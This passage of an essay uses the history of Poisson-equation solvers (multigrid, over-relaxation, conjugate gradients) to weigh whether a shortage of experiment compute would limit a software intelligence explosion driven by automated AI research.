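# Insight or Cheap Experiments: What Drove Algorithmic Progress in Scientific Computing, and What It Implies for Automated AI Research

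## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from a computer with fewer operations, or a better result with the same number. Algorithms have improved greatly since the 1950s in scientific computing, the use of computers to simulate things like weather, airflow over a wing or the stresses in a bridge. Many of these simulations depend on solving large systems of linear equations. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson quoted an estimate that, over 25 years, better hardware made these systems about ten thousand times faster to solve, and better software made them about a million times faster.

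Mathematicians may have found better algorithms for scientific computing by thinking, or growing computing power may have let researchers try more ideas and keep the ones that worked. How much each contributed now bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI).

### The dispute

AI systems already do part of the research that improves AI systems. If they come to do nearly all of it, a company could multiply its research staff by running more copies of a model. Some people expect this to cause a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, without additional hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the main objection. Machine learning researchers have to run experiments to learn whether their ideas work. Experiments take computing power ("compute"), and the field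 needs more of them as it uses up its easy ideas. Past some point, extra researchers would not speed up progress because they would be waiting for the same machines.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that the objection assumes thinking and compute are complements, so that more of one achieves little without more of the other. They might instead be substitutes, because a researcher who designs and selects experiments more carefully needs fewer of them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, draws the opposite conclusion from the sceptics' premise. AI companies want to know whether a training recipe works and care little about the theory behind it, so in Patel's view persistently trying many ideas, which AI systems do well, should speed the field up.

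Recent measurements have not settled the question. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half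 of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. If labour and compute rose together, one company's record over one year cannot show what effect each would have had alone.

A cleaner test would vary compute and hold the researchers constant. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose a similar experiment, which would give different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. They also note that little real-world data exists on finding new algorithms without much compute. The history of numerical algorithms is a rough substitute for such an experiment. It covers seventy years in which available computing power grew enormously, and the original papers often record what was run and on which machine.

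The answer also matters for policy. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, and estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Such a cap would slow development only to the extent that the research needs the compute.

### Experiment compute and reasoning compute

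An AI company can use research compute in two ways. Experiment compute is computing power used to test candidate algorithms, and reasoning compute is computing power used to run the AI systems that do the thinking. An AI system that works out by algebra how fast a new method will converge uses only reasoning compute. If it runs the method on a hundred test problems to find out, it also uses experiment compute.

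Arguments about "compute" go wrong when they mix compute for experiments with compute for reasoning. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) discusses earlier work that separated them as experiment compute and automation compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models only reasoning compute. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations, but they deliberately leave out the possibility that a shortage of experiments prevents one, and including it could lower that figure.

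Reasoning compute and experiment compute can run on the same chips, so a company with a fixed stock of hardware can trade one for the other. Numerical analysts in 1960 used no reasoning compute, because people did the thinking. They used machine time either to test algorithms or for production runs, the large calculations the algorithms were meant for. Their history is therefore informative about experiment compute. For a discovery that needed thought and hardly any machine time, automated researchers could in principle replace the thought with reasoning compute. They would also need experiment compute for a discovery that took thousands of runs.

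### A standard test problem

Comparing algorithms across seventy years requires a common task. The usual choice is the Poisson problem, which Stonko, Khuvis and Gobbert (2014) describe as a classical test for comparing solvers. In two dimensions the equation is

−(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = f.

For example, u could be the steady temperature of a thin square plate, and f the heat supplied at each point. The temperature along the edges is known, and the task is to find u everywhere inside.

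A computer cannot store the temperature at infinitely many points, so one lays a grid over the plate with spacing h and looks for u at the grid points only. In one direction, as Borzì, in *Introduction to multigrid methods*, shows, the second derivative at x is approximately [u(x−h) − 2u(x) + u(x+h)]/h². Adding the same expression for the other direction and multiplying by −h² gives one linear equation per point:

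4 × (value at the point) − (sum of the values at its four neighbours) = h²f.

Take a grid of 3 by 3 interior points and number them 1 to 9, row by row. Point 5, in the centre, has the neighbours 2, 4, 6 and 8, so its equation is 4u₅ − u₂ − u₄ − u₆ − u₈ = h²f₅. Point 1, in a corner, has only two interior neighbours. The other two lie on the edge of the plate, where the temperature is known, and those numbers move to the right-hand side. The nine equations have this matrix of coefficients:

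```
 4 -1  0 -1  0  0  0  0  0
-1  4 -1  0 -1  0  0  0  0
 0 -1  4  0  0 -1  0  0  0
-1  0  0  4 -1  0 -1  0  0
 0 -1  0 -1  4 -1  0 -1  0
 0  0 -1  0 -1  4  0  0 -1
 0  0  0 -1  0  0  4 -1  0
 0  0  0  0 -1  0 -1  4 -1
 0  0  0  0  0 -1  0 -1  4
```

Of its 81 entries, 48 are zero. The proportion of zeros rises quickly as the grid grows, because no row has more than five non-zero entries. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, the number of unknowns, n, is 1,000,000, and the matrix has a trillion entries, of which only about five million are non-zero. A matrix whose entries are mostly zero is called a sparse matrix, and a program saves a great deal of work by storing and processing only the non-zero entries.

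A direct method reaches the solution in a fixed number of steps. The standard example is Gaussian elimination, which uses the first equation to remove u₁ from all the others, the next to remove u₂, and so on until one unknown is left, then works backwards to find the others. An iterative method starts from a guess and improves it repeatedly until the error is small enough. The Gauss-Seidel method, for example, goes through the points in order and resets each value so that its equation holds, given the current values of its neighbours.

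For example, suppose the edges of the small grid have temperature zero and h²f equals 1 at every point. Elimination gives 1.125 at the centre. Gauss-Seidel, starting from zero everywhere, gives 0.406 after one sweep, 0.734 after two and 0.930 after three, after which the error roughly halves with every sweep. On the grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, however, the most persistent part of the error takes about 70,000 sweeps to halve, because each update uses only neighbouring values and corrections spread slowly across a large grid.

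### How the work grows

The table shows how the work grows with n for a two-dimensional grid, leaving out constant factors. The entries for iterative methods give the work needed to reduce the error by a fixed factor.

| Method | Kind | Work grows as | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense elimination | direct | n³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Banded elimination | direct | n² | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
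| Gauss-Seidel | iterative | n² | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Optimal successive over-relaxation | iterative | n^1.5 | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Conjugate gradients | iterative | n^1.5 | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Nested dissection | direct | n^1.5 | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 10⁹ |
| Conjugate gradients with modified incomplete factorisation | iterative | about n^1.25 | 5.6 × 10³ | 3.2 × 10⁷ |
| Multigrid | iterative | n | 10³ | 10⁶ |

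Counting updates explains the upper rows. Dense elimination treats every entry as possibly non-zero, so it updates up to n × n numbers for each of the n unknowns. Banded elimination needs only about √n × √n = n updates per unknown, because all the non-zero entries lie within √n places of the diagonal. A Gauss-Seidel sweep takes a number of updates proportional to n, and the number of sweeps also grows in proportion to n.

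Successive over-relaxation is Gauss-Seidel with each correction enlarged by a calculated factor, and conjugate gradients chooses each step using information from the previous ones. Both need about √n iterations. Demmel's textbook *Applied Numerical Linear Algebra* explains that methods that only average neighbouring values cannot be optimal, because information moves about one grid point per iteration and the grid is √n points across. Nested dissection eliminates unknowns in an order that creates few new non-zero entries. Modified incomplete factorisation is a preconditioner, an easily solved approximation to the system that makes an iterative method converge in fewer steps. Multigrid removes rapidly varying error on the fine grid and smooth error on coarser ones. Its work per unknown is constant, so its total work grows in proportion to n. No method can have a lower exponent, because writing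 down the answer takes n operations.

A claim that algorithms improved "a millionfold" means little without the size of the problem, because the saving depends on n. Replacing banded elimination with multigrid reduces the number of operations by a factor of 1,000 at n = 1,000 and by a factor of 1,000,000 at n = 1,000,000. On a machine that performs a billion operations per second, and still ignoring constants, solving the larger problem would take about 32 years with dense elimination, 17 minutes with banded elimination and a thousandth of a second with multigrid.

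Constants can reverse the ranking of two methods on small problems. The course handout *An Example of the Importance of Algorithms* includes them in its timings for a three-dimensional Poisson problem, which use figures from a 1983 book by John Rice. With 10 grid points along each side, the alternating direction method of 1955 takes 0.30 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 0.27 milliseconds for over-relaxation, which the handout dates to 1954. With 1,000 points along each side, the older method takes 21.9 hours and the newer one 44.6 minutes.

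An improvement is scale-dependent if its advantage grows with the size of the problem or the training run. Such improvements also occur in AI. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new model design saves about 10% of compute in a small training run and 75% in a run 100,000 times larger.

### Four routes from hardware to algorithms

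In his 2013 essay, Hanson observed that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates in several fields, even though large companies make hardware and scattered individuals make algorithms. He suspected that better hardware was driving the progress in algorithms, because there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of them hard to explore on a slow machine. Matthew Barnett later developed the argument in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which lists three possible sources of algorithmic progress.

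One driver of algorithmic progress is theoretical insight that people can use immediately. It depends little on hardware, and having a fixed amount of compute for experiments would not limit it.

Another is insight that is useful only on larger machines. The idea may be decades old, but a cruder method does as well or better on the problems that existing machines can solve. The alternating direction method on its 10-point grid is a small example. People start using the algorithm when they get more hardware, but the hardware did not help anyone find it.

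Barnett's remaining source is experimentation. Testing all the reasonable candidates may take a lot of compute, in which case cheaper computing leads directly to more discoveries. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion have this source in mind, and it is the only one of the three where a shortage of experiment compute prevents the discovery itself.

Barnett argues, tentatively, that insight alone cannot explain why algorithms and hardware improved at similar rates, whereas the two routes that involve hardware can. That is fair, but the similar rates are weak evidence for experimentation in particular. Suppose a method whose work is proportional to the problem size, n, replaces one whose work is proportional to n², and nobody has another idea for thirty years. Each time machines become ten times faster, users can solve problems ten times larger in the same time, and at that size the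 new method's advantage over the old one is also ten times larger. Measured algorithmic progress would keep pace with hardware exactly, even if nobody ran any experiments.

Demand is a fourth route, missing from Barnett's list. When the largest problem a machine can handle has a few hundred unknowns, elimination is good enough and people have little reason to look for a better method. A machine that can hold a million unknowns makes the n² methods too slow, which gives people a reason to search. The search may need only pencil and paper and a few small tests. Demand differs from insight that waits for larger machines because the idea doesn't exist yet. For AI research, the more important difference is between demand and experimentation, because companies that already carry out enormous training runs have enough reason to search for better algorithms even if experiment compute never grows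 again.

### Telling the routes apart

One way to classify a discovery is to ask whether theory or experiment came first. If a convergence proof or a hand calculation preceded the first serious program, the discovery probably didn't come from trial and error. If a method worked for years before anyone could explain it, computing probably contributed more. Publication dates are an imperfect guide to the order, because authors tend to publish the derivation and leave out the runs that failed.

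How large were the decisive experiments compared with the production runs of the day? The table shows how wide the gap could be. A test with 1,000 unknowns takes a thousandth of the computation of a production run with 1,000,000 if the method is multigrid, and a millionth if it is Gauss-Seidel. The number of tests also matters, since a thousand tests that each take a thousandth of the computation add up to one production run. In AI, the corresponding disagreement is over whether small experiments are informative. Forethought considers the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, such as those using 1% of a company's compute.

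The hardest question is whether less compute would have prevented the discovery of a method or only its use. With a machine a thousand times slower, a numerical analyst could still have compared two methods on a 32 by 32 grid and seen which needed fewer iterations, though a simulation with a million unknowns would have had to wait. But if a method's merits appear only in very large runs, or if its designers had to try thousands of variants to adjust it, a slower machine might have prevented the discovery too. We can't rerun history with less compute, but we can compare countries that had weaker machines, or periods when processors stopped getting faster, with the rest of the record.

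## The record of multigrid

On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, Gauss-Seidel can take about 70,000 sweeps to halve an error that multigrid halves with little more work than a single sweep. Soviet mathematicians proved in the 1960s that multigrid's total work grows only in proportion to the number of unknowns, n, yet hardly anyone used the method until the late 1970s. This gap makes multigrid a good case for separating what theory contributed from what people learned only by running programs.

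### How the method works

The grid equations have the form Au = b, where A is the matrix of coefficients and u is the solution. For a current guess v, the error E = u − v is unknown, but a program can easily compute the residual r = b − Av, which measures how far v is from satisfying each equation. Since Au = b, the error satisfies AE = r. Finding the error therefore means solving another system with the same matrix, which seems no easier than solving the original one.

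When Gauss-Seidel resets the value at a point, the error there becomes the average of the errors at the four neighbouring points. Averaging quickly flattens an error that alternates in sign from one point to the next, but hardly changes an error that forms one broad hill across the plate. After a few sweeps the remaining error is smooth. A smooth function needs far fewer points to describe it, so the program can solve AE = r approximately on a coarser grid. Nicolaides (1979), in *On Some Theoretical and Practical Aspects of Multigrid Methods*, states that three sweeps make any starting error in the Poisson problem smooth enough for this.

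One multigrid cycle goes as follows:

1. Do a few Gauss-Seidel sweeps on the fine grid.
2. Compute the residual and average it onto a grid with twice the spacing.
3. Solve the error equation on that coarser grid.
4. Interpolate the resulting error back to the fine grid and add it to the guess.
5. Do another sweep or two, to remove the roughness that interpolation introduces.

The equation in step 3 is also a Poisson problem, with about a quarter as many unknowns. The program solves it by the same five steps, using a third grid, and so on. The grids shrink from 31 by 31 interior points to 15 by 15, 7 by 7, 3 by 3 and finally a single point, where one division gives the answer. An error that looks smooth on the finest grid looks rough on one of the coarser ones, where the sweeps remove it with little computation.

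### Predicting the speed on paper

The mathematician Achi Brandt calculated how fast such a method should converge in *Multi-Level Adaptive Solutions to Boundary-Value Problems* (1977), the paper that made multigrid widely known. He used local mode analysis, which involves ignoring the edges of the grid, treating the error as a sum of waves, and calculating what one sweep does to each wave.

Take a single wave, whose value at the point in column j and row k is c·e^(i(θ₁j + θ₂k)). Here c is the amplitude, and θ₁ and θ₂ give the change of phase from one point to the next in the two directions. If θ is π, the wave alternates in sign at every point, and if θ is π/2, it repeats every four points. A sweep that runs left to right and bottom to top has already updated two of a point's four neighbours when it reaches the point, so the new error E′ satisfies

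4E′(j,k) = E′(j−1,k) + E′(j,k−1) + E(j+1,k) + E(j,k+1).

Substituting the wave, with c′ for its new amplitude, gives the factor by which one sweep shrinks it:

μ = |c′/c| = |e^(iθ₁) + e^(iθ₂)| / |4 − e^(−iθ₁) − e^(−iθ₂)|.

For waves with the same length in both directions this simplifies to 1/√(5 − 4cos θ), which gives the following values.

| Wavelength in grid spacings | Fraction left after one sweep | Fraction left after three sweeps |
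|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A grid with twice the spacing can represent waves longer than four of the original spacings, so the sweeps on the fine grid need to reduce only the waves for which θ₁ or θ₂ lies between π/2 and π. The smoothing factor is the largest μ among these waves, which is the μ of the wave that the sweeps reduce most slowly.

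To find it, set θ₁ = π/2. The formula then becomes

μ² = (1 + sin θ₂) / (9 − 4cos θ₂ + sin θ₂).

Rearranging shows that μ² is at most 1/4 whenever 3sin θ₂ + 4cos θ₂ is at most 5. This always holds, because the largest value of that sum is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which it reaches when sin θ₂ = 3/5 and cos θ₂ = 4/5. Raising θ₁ above π/2 lowers the maximum of μ, so the smoothing factor of Gauss-Seidel for the Poisson problem is exactly 0.5.

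Brandt measured computation in work units, each equal to one sweep over the finest grid. A sweep over the next grid takes a quarter of a unit, the one after that a sixteenth, and one sweep over each grid takes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 units in total. Together, these sweeps halve the amplitude of each wave once, on the grid where it is rough. The predicted convergence factor per unit of work is therefore 0.5^(3/4) = 0.595, and about 4.4 units reduce the error tenfold. This prediction does not depend on the number of unknowns.

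This isn't a proof, since real grids have edges and the corrections from coarse grids are imperfect. Wesseling (1995), in lecture notes also titled *Introduction to Multigrid Methods*, gives an exact argument of about a page for a one-dimensional version of the problem. One correction from the coarser grid followed by one sweep reduces the largest residual to at most 5/12 of its previous size, whatever the spacing. Wesseling notes that in more general cases, the rigorous proofs give looser estimates than mode analysis. The sharper estimate from mode analysis is also more useful to a programmer, because a program that converges more slowly than predicted probably contains a mistake.

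### A proof that few people used

Coarse-grid correction is older than multigrid. In the 1930s and 1940s the British engineer Richard Southwell and his co-workers solved engineering problems by relaxation on desk calculators. The person calculating chose which point to correct next, and Griffin and Varga (1963), in *Numerical solution of plane elasticity problems*, remark that the method works well when human insight guides this choice. Southwell also corrected whole blocks of points together. Nicolaides traces the general idea of coarse-grid correction to this "block relaxation", but adds that people long regarded it as a way to speed up a slow iteration. They made the reduced system very small so they could solve it directly.

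The Moscow mathematician Radii Fedorenko described an iteration with two grids in 1961. The decisive step came in *The speed of convergence of one iterative process* (Fedorenko, 1964), which the journal received in May 1963. Fedorenko saw that the smaller system on the coarse grid has the same form as the original, so the same method can solve it. Nicolaides calls this an "outstanding idea". For the Poisson problem on a square, Fedorenko proved that the work grows in proportion to n, the number of unknowns. Nikolai Bakhvalov extended the result in 1966 to a much wider class of equations, with coefficients that may vary smoothly in space.

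In order of publication, then, theory came first. Fedorenko also worked on plasma physics and may have noticed in practical calculations how quickly errors become smooth. But a few sweeps on a small grid are enough to show this, and people relaxing grids by hand could have seen it on paper. Nothing about the discovery suggests that it depended on much computing.

Fedorenko proved that multigrid could solve a problem with n unknowns in about 210,000n operations. Roughly 50n are enough in practice, but nobody could learn that from the proof. In his 1977 paper, Brandt attributed the long neglect that followed to such estimates, which he said discouraged people from developing the method.

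A comparison with successive over-relaxation, a standard method of the time, makes the account believable. For the Poisson problem, over-relaxation needs roughly 5n^1.5 operations to reduce the error a hundredfold. A method that needs 210,000n operations is faster only above about 1.8 billion unknowns, far more than any computer of the 1960s could store. A method that needs 50n is faster above about 100 unknowns, a 10-by-10 grid. Multigrid would therefore already have been worth using in 1964, although anyone who took the bound at face value would have classed it as an insight that had to wait for much larger machines.

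A very small experiment could have corrected the impression. On a 32 by 32 grid, 50n is about 51,000 operations, which would take about five seconds on a machine that performs 10,000 operations per second. The neglect of multigrid is therefore evidence that experiments matter, since a theorem alone gave a badly misleading idea of the method's value, but not that the experiments had to be large.

Other accounts support Brandt's explanation only in part. Wesseling agrees that the theoretical estimates were pessimistic and that nobody put the method into practice at the time, but doesn't claim that the estimates were the reason. Astrakhantsev and Rukhovets continued the work in Leningrad with *The method of relaxation on a sequence of meshes for elliptic equations* (1981). By the 1990s researchers at the Keldysh Institute in Moscow were using a variant to construct computational grids in regions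 of complicated shape, according to Zhukov and Feodoritova's *Solution of the Elliptic Equations by Multigrid Method Using Chebyshev's Iterations* (1996), which credits the method to Fedorenko. *Parallel Algebro-Geometric Multigrid Methods for Unstructured Grids*, by Batalov, Gurin and Il'in, credits both Fedorenko and Bakhvalov but doesn't discuss why others were slow to adopt the method. The loose constant is a plausible cause, and scarce machine time in the Soviet Union may have been another.

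### The experiments of 1970 to 1972

The multigrid method that people eventually adopted owes more to running programs. Brandt reports experiments at the Weizmann Institute between 1970 and 1972. The institute's own short history gives 1972 as the year its scientists devised the approach, and fluid dynamics as the first application. The runs came before the theory during these years. Some early versions converged poorly, and mode analysis explained why only later.

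A standard example, though not necessarily one Brandt met, shows how mode analysis explains a failure. The Jacobi method differs from Gauss-Seidel only in that it computes all the new values from the old ones. Each sweep multiplies the size of a wave by |cos θ₁ + cos θ₂|/2, which equals 1 when both angles are π. An error that alternates in sign from each point to the next therefore flips sign with each sweep and never shrinks, so multigrid with Jacobi sweeps fails. Moving each value only four fifths of the way to its new value fixes this and gives a smoothing factor of 0.6.

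The other example is a plate that conducts heat a hundred times better in one direction than in the other. Gauss-Seidel then averages almost entirely along the more conductive direction. An error that is smooth in that direction and rough in the other barely changes, so the smoothing factor rises from 0.5 to about 0.98. The coarser grid can't represent this error, so the method slows down. The remedy is to solve for all the points on each line along the more conductive direction together.

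An experimenter without the theory would see only that a program converges slowly, and could not easily tell whether the method was poorly chosen or the program had a bug. With the theory, a few lines of algebra identify the wave responsible and often suggest a fix. Once Brandt had mode analysis, he could use it instead of experiments for much of the sorting of good variants from bad ones. It also made it possible to apply conclusions from a small grid to a large one, much as AI researchers predict the results of large training runs using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to small runs.

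Brandt still had to test the predictions on difficult problems. In transonic flow, air moves slower than sound in some places and faster in others. The governing equation is nonlinear and changes its mathematical type where the flow passes the speed of sound, so the constant coefficients assumed in mode analysis are a crude approximation. On a 64 by 32 grid, Brandt measured convergence factors of 0.52 to 0.53, against a prediction of 0.55. Analysis alone could not have shown that the agreement would be so good, but the experiments that were needed used only 2,048 grid points.

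Brandt gives the time for solving the Poisson problem with n grid points on a CDC CYBER 173, a 1970s mainframe, as about 40n microseconds. A 64 by 64 grid has 4,096 points, so one such test would take about 0.16 seconds, and ten thousand would take 27 minutes. Tests during development must have taken longer, because the early versions converged more slowly and flow problems need more arithmetic at each point. Even if they took a hundred times as long, each would take only 16 seconds.

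Suppose Brandt's computer had been a thousand times slower. Solving the Poisson problem on the same grid would have taken under three minutes, and on an 8-by-8 grid about 2.6 seconds. The experiments would have been tedious but possible, though the most demanding flow tests might have had to wait. The slower machine would have been a much bigger problem for people who wanted to use the method. At 40 microseconds per unknown, a problem with a million unknowns takes 40 seconds on the CYBER, ignoring its memory limits, and would take 11 hours on the slower machine.

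### What it took to persuade people

Publication counts suggest that Brandt's 1977 paper changed the field. The bibliography Wesseling tabulates contains six works on multigrid from 1964 to 1975, 11 from 1977, 70 from 1981 and 149 from 1985. Wesseling describes Brandt's earlier paper as the first with practical results, and says the 1977 paper drew wide attention by setting out both the principles and the practical benefit. Computers also became more powerful during these years, so more people had problems large enough to need a better method. The counts cannot show how much of the growth in publications came from this demand and how much from Brandt's evidence.

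The German mathematician Wolfgang Hackbusch discovered multigrid independently in the 1970s. Perhaps the idea is not very difficult once somebody looks for it, or perhaps larger machines had given more people a reason to look. Either way, discovering it didn't require an extensive search through candidate algorithms.

Hackbusch's main contribution was a general theory of why the method works. Let S be the matrix that describes what one sweep does to the error, R the averaging of residuals onto the coarser grid, P the interpolation back, and A_c the coarse-grid matrix. After m sweeps and an exact coarse-grid correction, the new error is

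(A⁻¹ − P A_c⁻¹ R) (A S^m) E.

The left factor in the formula measures how well the coarse grid approximates the fine one, and the factor next to E measures how smooth the sweeps have made the error. Hackbusch required the size of the left factor to be at most C/‖A‖, for some constant C, and the size of the other at most η(m)‖A‖, where η(m) tends to zero as m grows. Neither C nor η may depend on the grid spacing. The product is then at most C·η(m), which is below 1 on every grid with enough sweeps.

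A mathematician can check the two conditions separately for a new equation, so the theory applies far more widely than a calculation for the Poisson problem. But the value of C is usually unknown or pessimistic. The theory guarantees that some number of sweeps is enough, but it usually doesn't establish whether that number is two or twenty.

Nicolaides started from this complaint. The theory predicted that the work is proportional to n for sufficiently large n, but it generally didn't give the constant. Mode analysis could supply the constant, but it had well-known difficulties. The alternative was to solve a representative set of problems on a computer and see what happened. Most of the tests concerned the Poisson problem and varied the details of the algorithm, such as the number of sweeps before and after each coarse-grid correction. In one set of runs, Nicolaides tried to save work by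 changing how the program computed and transferred the residual. Other runs used coefficients that varied smoothly, jumped or became singular.

Nicolaides used a shared CDC 6400, and the main comparison of sweep counts was on a grid with 961 unknowns. The program stored at most 16 numbers per unknown, or about 15,000 in all. On this modest scale, Nicolaides confirmed that the method was as efficient as theory predicted, almost regardless of the grid spacing, and that smoothly varying coefficients caused no essential loss. Several problems with singular coefficients also worked without special treatment, although such coefficients can cause serious trouble for a program that lacks special relaxation methods. The results showed potential users how far a simple program could go before it needed adapting, which the theorems had left open.

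Even so, Wesseling recalls much debate and scepticism about the merits of multigrid, and says that people got satisfactory results only once they had learned enough about the method. This may be because, as in the Jacobi example, a newcomer could make one reasonable-looking choice and end up with a method that did not converge. Some researchers responded with stronger and clearer convergence proofs. Others wrote reliable programs that people could use without understanding how they worked, and Brandt published a guide for those who wanted to write their own.

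Fedorenko and Bakhvalov had a proof with the best possible exponent, but it led to almost nothing for about a decade. People learned practical details, such as which smoother suits which equation, by trying the method on their own problems. This is the best argument in the multigrid record for the importance of running programs. However, much of what these people needed was skilled labour and the time to learn the method, find mistakes and write dependable software. Machines like the CDC 6400 were already fast enough for the tests.

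### Algebraic multigrid

The methods described so far need a sequence of grids, which is awkward when the points lie irregularly around a complicated object. In the early 1980s Brandt, Stephen McCormick and John Ruge developed algebraic multigrid, which constructs the coarser levels from the matrix alone. The error that remains after relaxation varies slowly between unknowns linked by large coefficients, so the program first identifies these strong links. Usually, unknown i counts as strongly dependent on unknown j if the coefficient linking them is at least a quarter as large as the largest such coefficient in row i. The program then keeps a subset of the unknowns as the coarser level, chosen so that every unknown outside the subset depends strongly on some within it.

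On the plate that conducts heat a hundred times better in one direction, the links in the poor direction are a hundredth as large as the others and fail the test. The program then coarsens only along the good direction, where the error is smooth. The rule automatically handles a problem that someone would otherwise have to notice and fix by changing the smoother. The principle came from the theory of relaxation, but people use the threshold of a quarter because it works well on many problems, and they adjust it when it doesn't.

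Batalov and colleagues call implementations of algebraic multigrid ubiquitous in scientific computing, and their own work shows how multigrid research today uses both theory and experiment. They test two variants of a method that uses a hierarchy of grids as a preconditioner for conjugate gradients. The simpler variant goes through the grids once per iteration, and its convergence analysis is straightforward. The other carries out a few extra iterations on every grid, which keeps changing the preconditioner. The standard theory therefore no longer applies, and the analysis has to be empirical.

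On a three-dimensional grid with 128 points along each side, or 2.1 million unknowns, they tried four combinations of extra iterations, using three to seven grids. With seven grids, the combination that theory covers needed 234 iterations and 16.5 seconds, while the best of the others needed 17 iterations and 3.7 seconds. When each used the number of grids that suited it best, the times were 6.3 and 3.1 seconds. The trial runs thus found a combination that was at least twice as fast, which the available theory had not predicted. Some researchers have since used automated search to make such choices.

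The twenty runs in this comparison took less than three minutes in total on one processor, though the team had presumably tried other settings beforehand. A smaller test would have given much the same iteration counts. For most numbers of grids, the tuned variant took 17 iterations with either 64 or 256 points along each side. The run on the small grid took 0.43 seconds, and the run on the large one, with 16.8 million unknowns, took 30 seconds.

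## The record of conjugate gradients and preconditioning

Multigrid spread slowly partly because a theorem made it look worse than it was. Early experiments also made conjugate gradients, an iterative method that Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published in 1952, look worse than it was. The method took about 25 years to become the usual choice for large, sparse, symmetric systems. In the meantime, many of the largest programs used successive over-relaxation, whose one required parameter could be calculated from theory.

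### The over-relaxation factor

Successive over-relaxation multiplies every Gauss-Seidel correction by a factor ω between 1 and 2. David Young established its mathematical framework in his 1950 Harvard doctoral thesis, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *David M. Young, Jr. Personal Profile*. Stanley Frankel introduced the method at the same time.

Young's theory covers systems whose unknowns fall into two groups, like the squares of a chessboard, with links only between the groups. Suppose one sweep of the Jacobi method multiplies some pattern of error by μ. Young showed that one over-relaxation sweep multiplies a corresponding pattern by λ, where

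(λ + ω − 1)² = λω²μ².

Setting ω = 1 gives λ = μ², so Gauss-Seidel converges twice as fast as Jacobi. To find the best ω, write λ = s², which turns the equation into s² − ωμs + ω − 1 = 0. As ω rises from 1, the larger root of this quadratic falls until the two roots meet. Beyond that point the roots are complex and the size of λ is ω − 1, which grows with ω. The best choice is therefore the value at which the roots meet for the largest μ:

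ω = 2 / (1 + √(1 − μ²)).

For the Poisson problem on a square with sides of length 1, the largest μ is cos(πh), where h is the grid spacing. With 3 by 3 interior points, this gives ω = 1.17, and each sweep eventually leaves 17% of the error, compared with 50% for Gauss-Seidel. The next table shows what different factors achieve on the 1,000 by 1,000 grid.

| Factor ω | Sweeps to halve the most persistent error |
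|---|---|
| 1 (Gauss-Seidel) | 70,000 |
| 1.17 (best on the 3 by 3 grid) | 50,000 |
| 1.95 | 1,800 |
| 1.994 (best on this grid) | 110 |

Someone who found the best factor by trial on the small grid and then used it on the large one would have gained very little. Young's formula gives the best factor for any spacing without trial runs. On irregular regions μ isn't known in advance, so users had to estimate it, but they knew from the theory which quantity to estimate.

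Large machines came after the theory. Saad and van der Vorst report in *Iterative Solution of Linear Systems in the 20-th Century* that in 1960 the Bettis Atomic Power Laboratory used a program daily that could solve systems of 20,000 equations this way. By 1965 people were solving systems of about 100,000 equations in nuclear reactor calculations.

### How conjugate gradients works

When A is symmetric and xᵀAx is positive for every nonzero x, as in the Poisson problem, the solution of Ax = b is also the lowest point of the function f(x) = ½xᵀAx − bᵀx. With two unknowns, the graph of f is a bowl, and the residual r = b − Ax points in the steepest downhill direction. An older method, steepest descent, moves along r to the lowest point in that direction, computes the new residual and repeats. In a long, narrow bowl it zigzags, because each step partly undoes the earlier ones.

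Conjugate gradients avoids this by choosing directions that do not interfere. Two directions p and q are conjugate if pᵀAq = 0. If f is already at its lowest along p, a step along q then keeps it so. The method starts with x = 0, r = b and p = r, and repeats four operations:

1. Compute α = rᵀr / pᵀAp, the distance to the lowest point along p.
2. Replace x by x + αp.
3. Compute the new residual, r′ = r − αAp.
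4. Compute β = r′ᵀr′ / rᵀr and take r′ + βp as the next direction.

These formulas make each new direction conjugate to all the earlier ones, even though the program stores only the latest. The method uses the matrix only to compute the product Ap and never modifies it, so it creates no new non-zero entries.

After m steps, x minimizes f over all combinations of the first m directions. Since n conjugate directions span the whole space, exact arithmetic gives the solution in at most n steps. Golub and O'Leary (1989), in *Some History of the Conjugate Gradient and Lanczos Algorithms*, note that k steps are enough if A has only k distinct eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Av = λv for some non-zero vector v.

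On the 3 by 3 grid with h²f = 1 at every point, conjugate gradients gives a centre value of 0.75 after one step, 1.091 after two and the exact answer, 1.125, after three. Gauss-Seidel reaches only 0.930 after three sweeps. Conjugate gradients solves for all nine unknowns in three steps because this symmetrical problem involves only three distinct eigenvalues.

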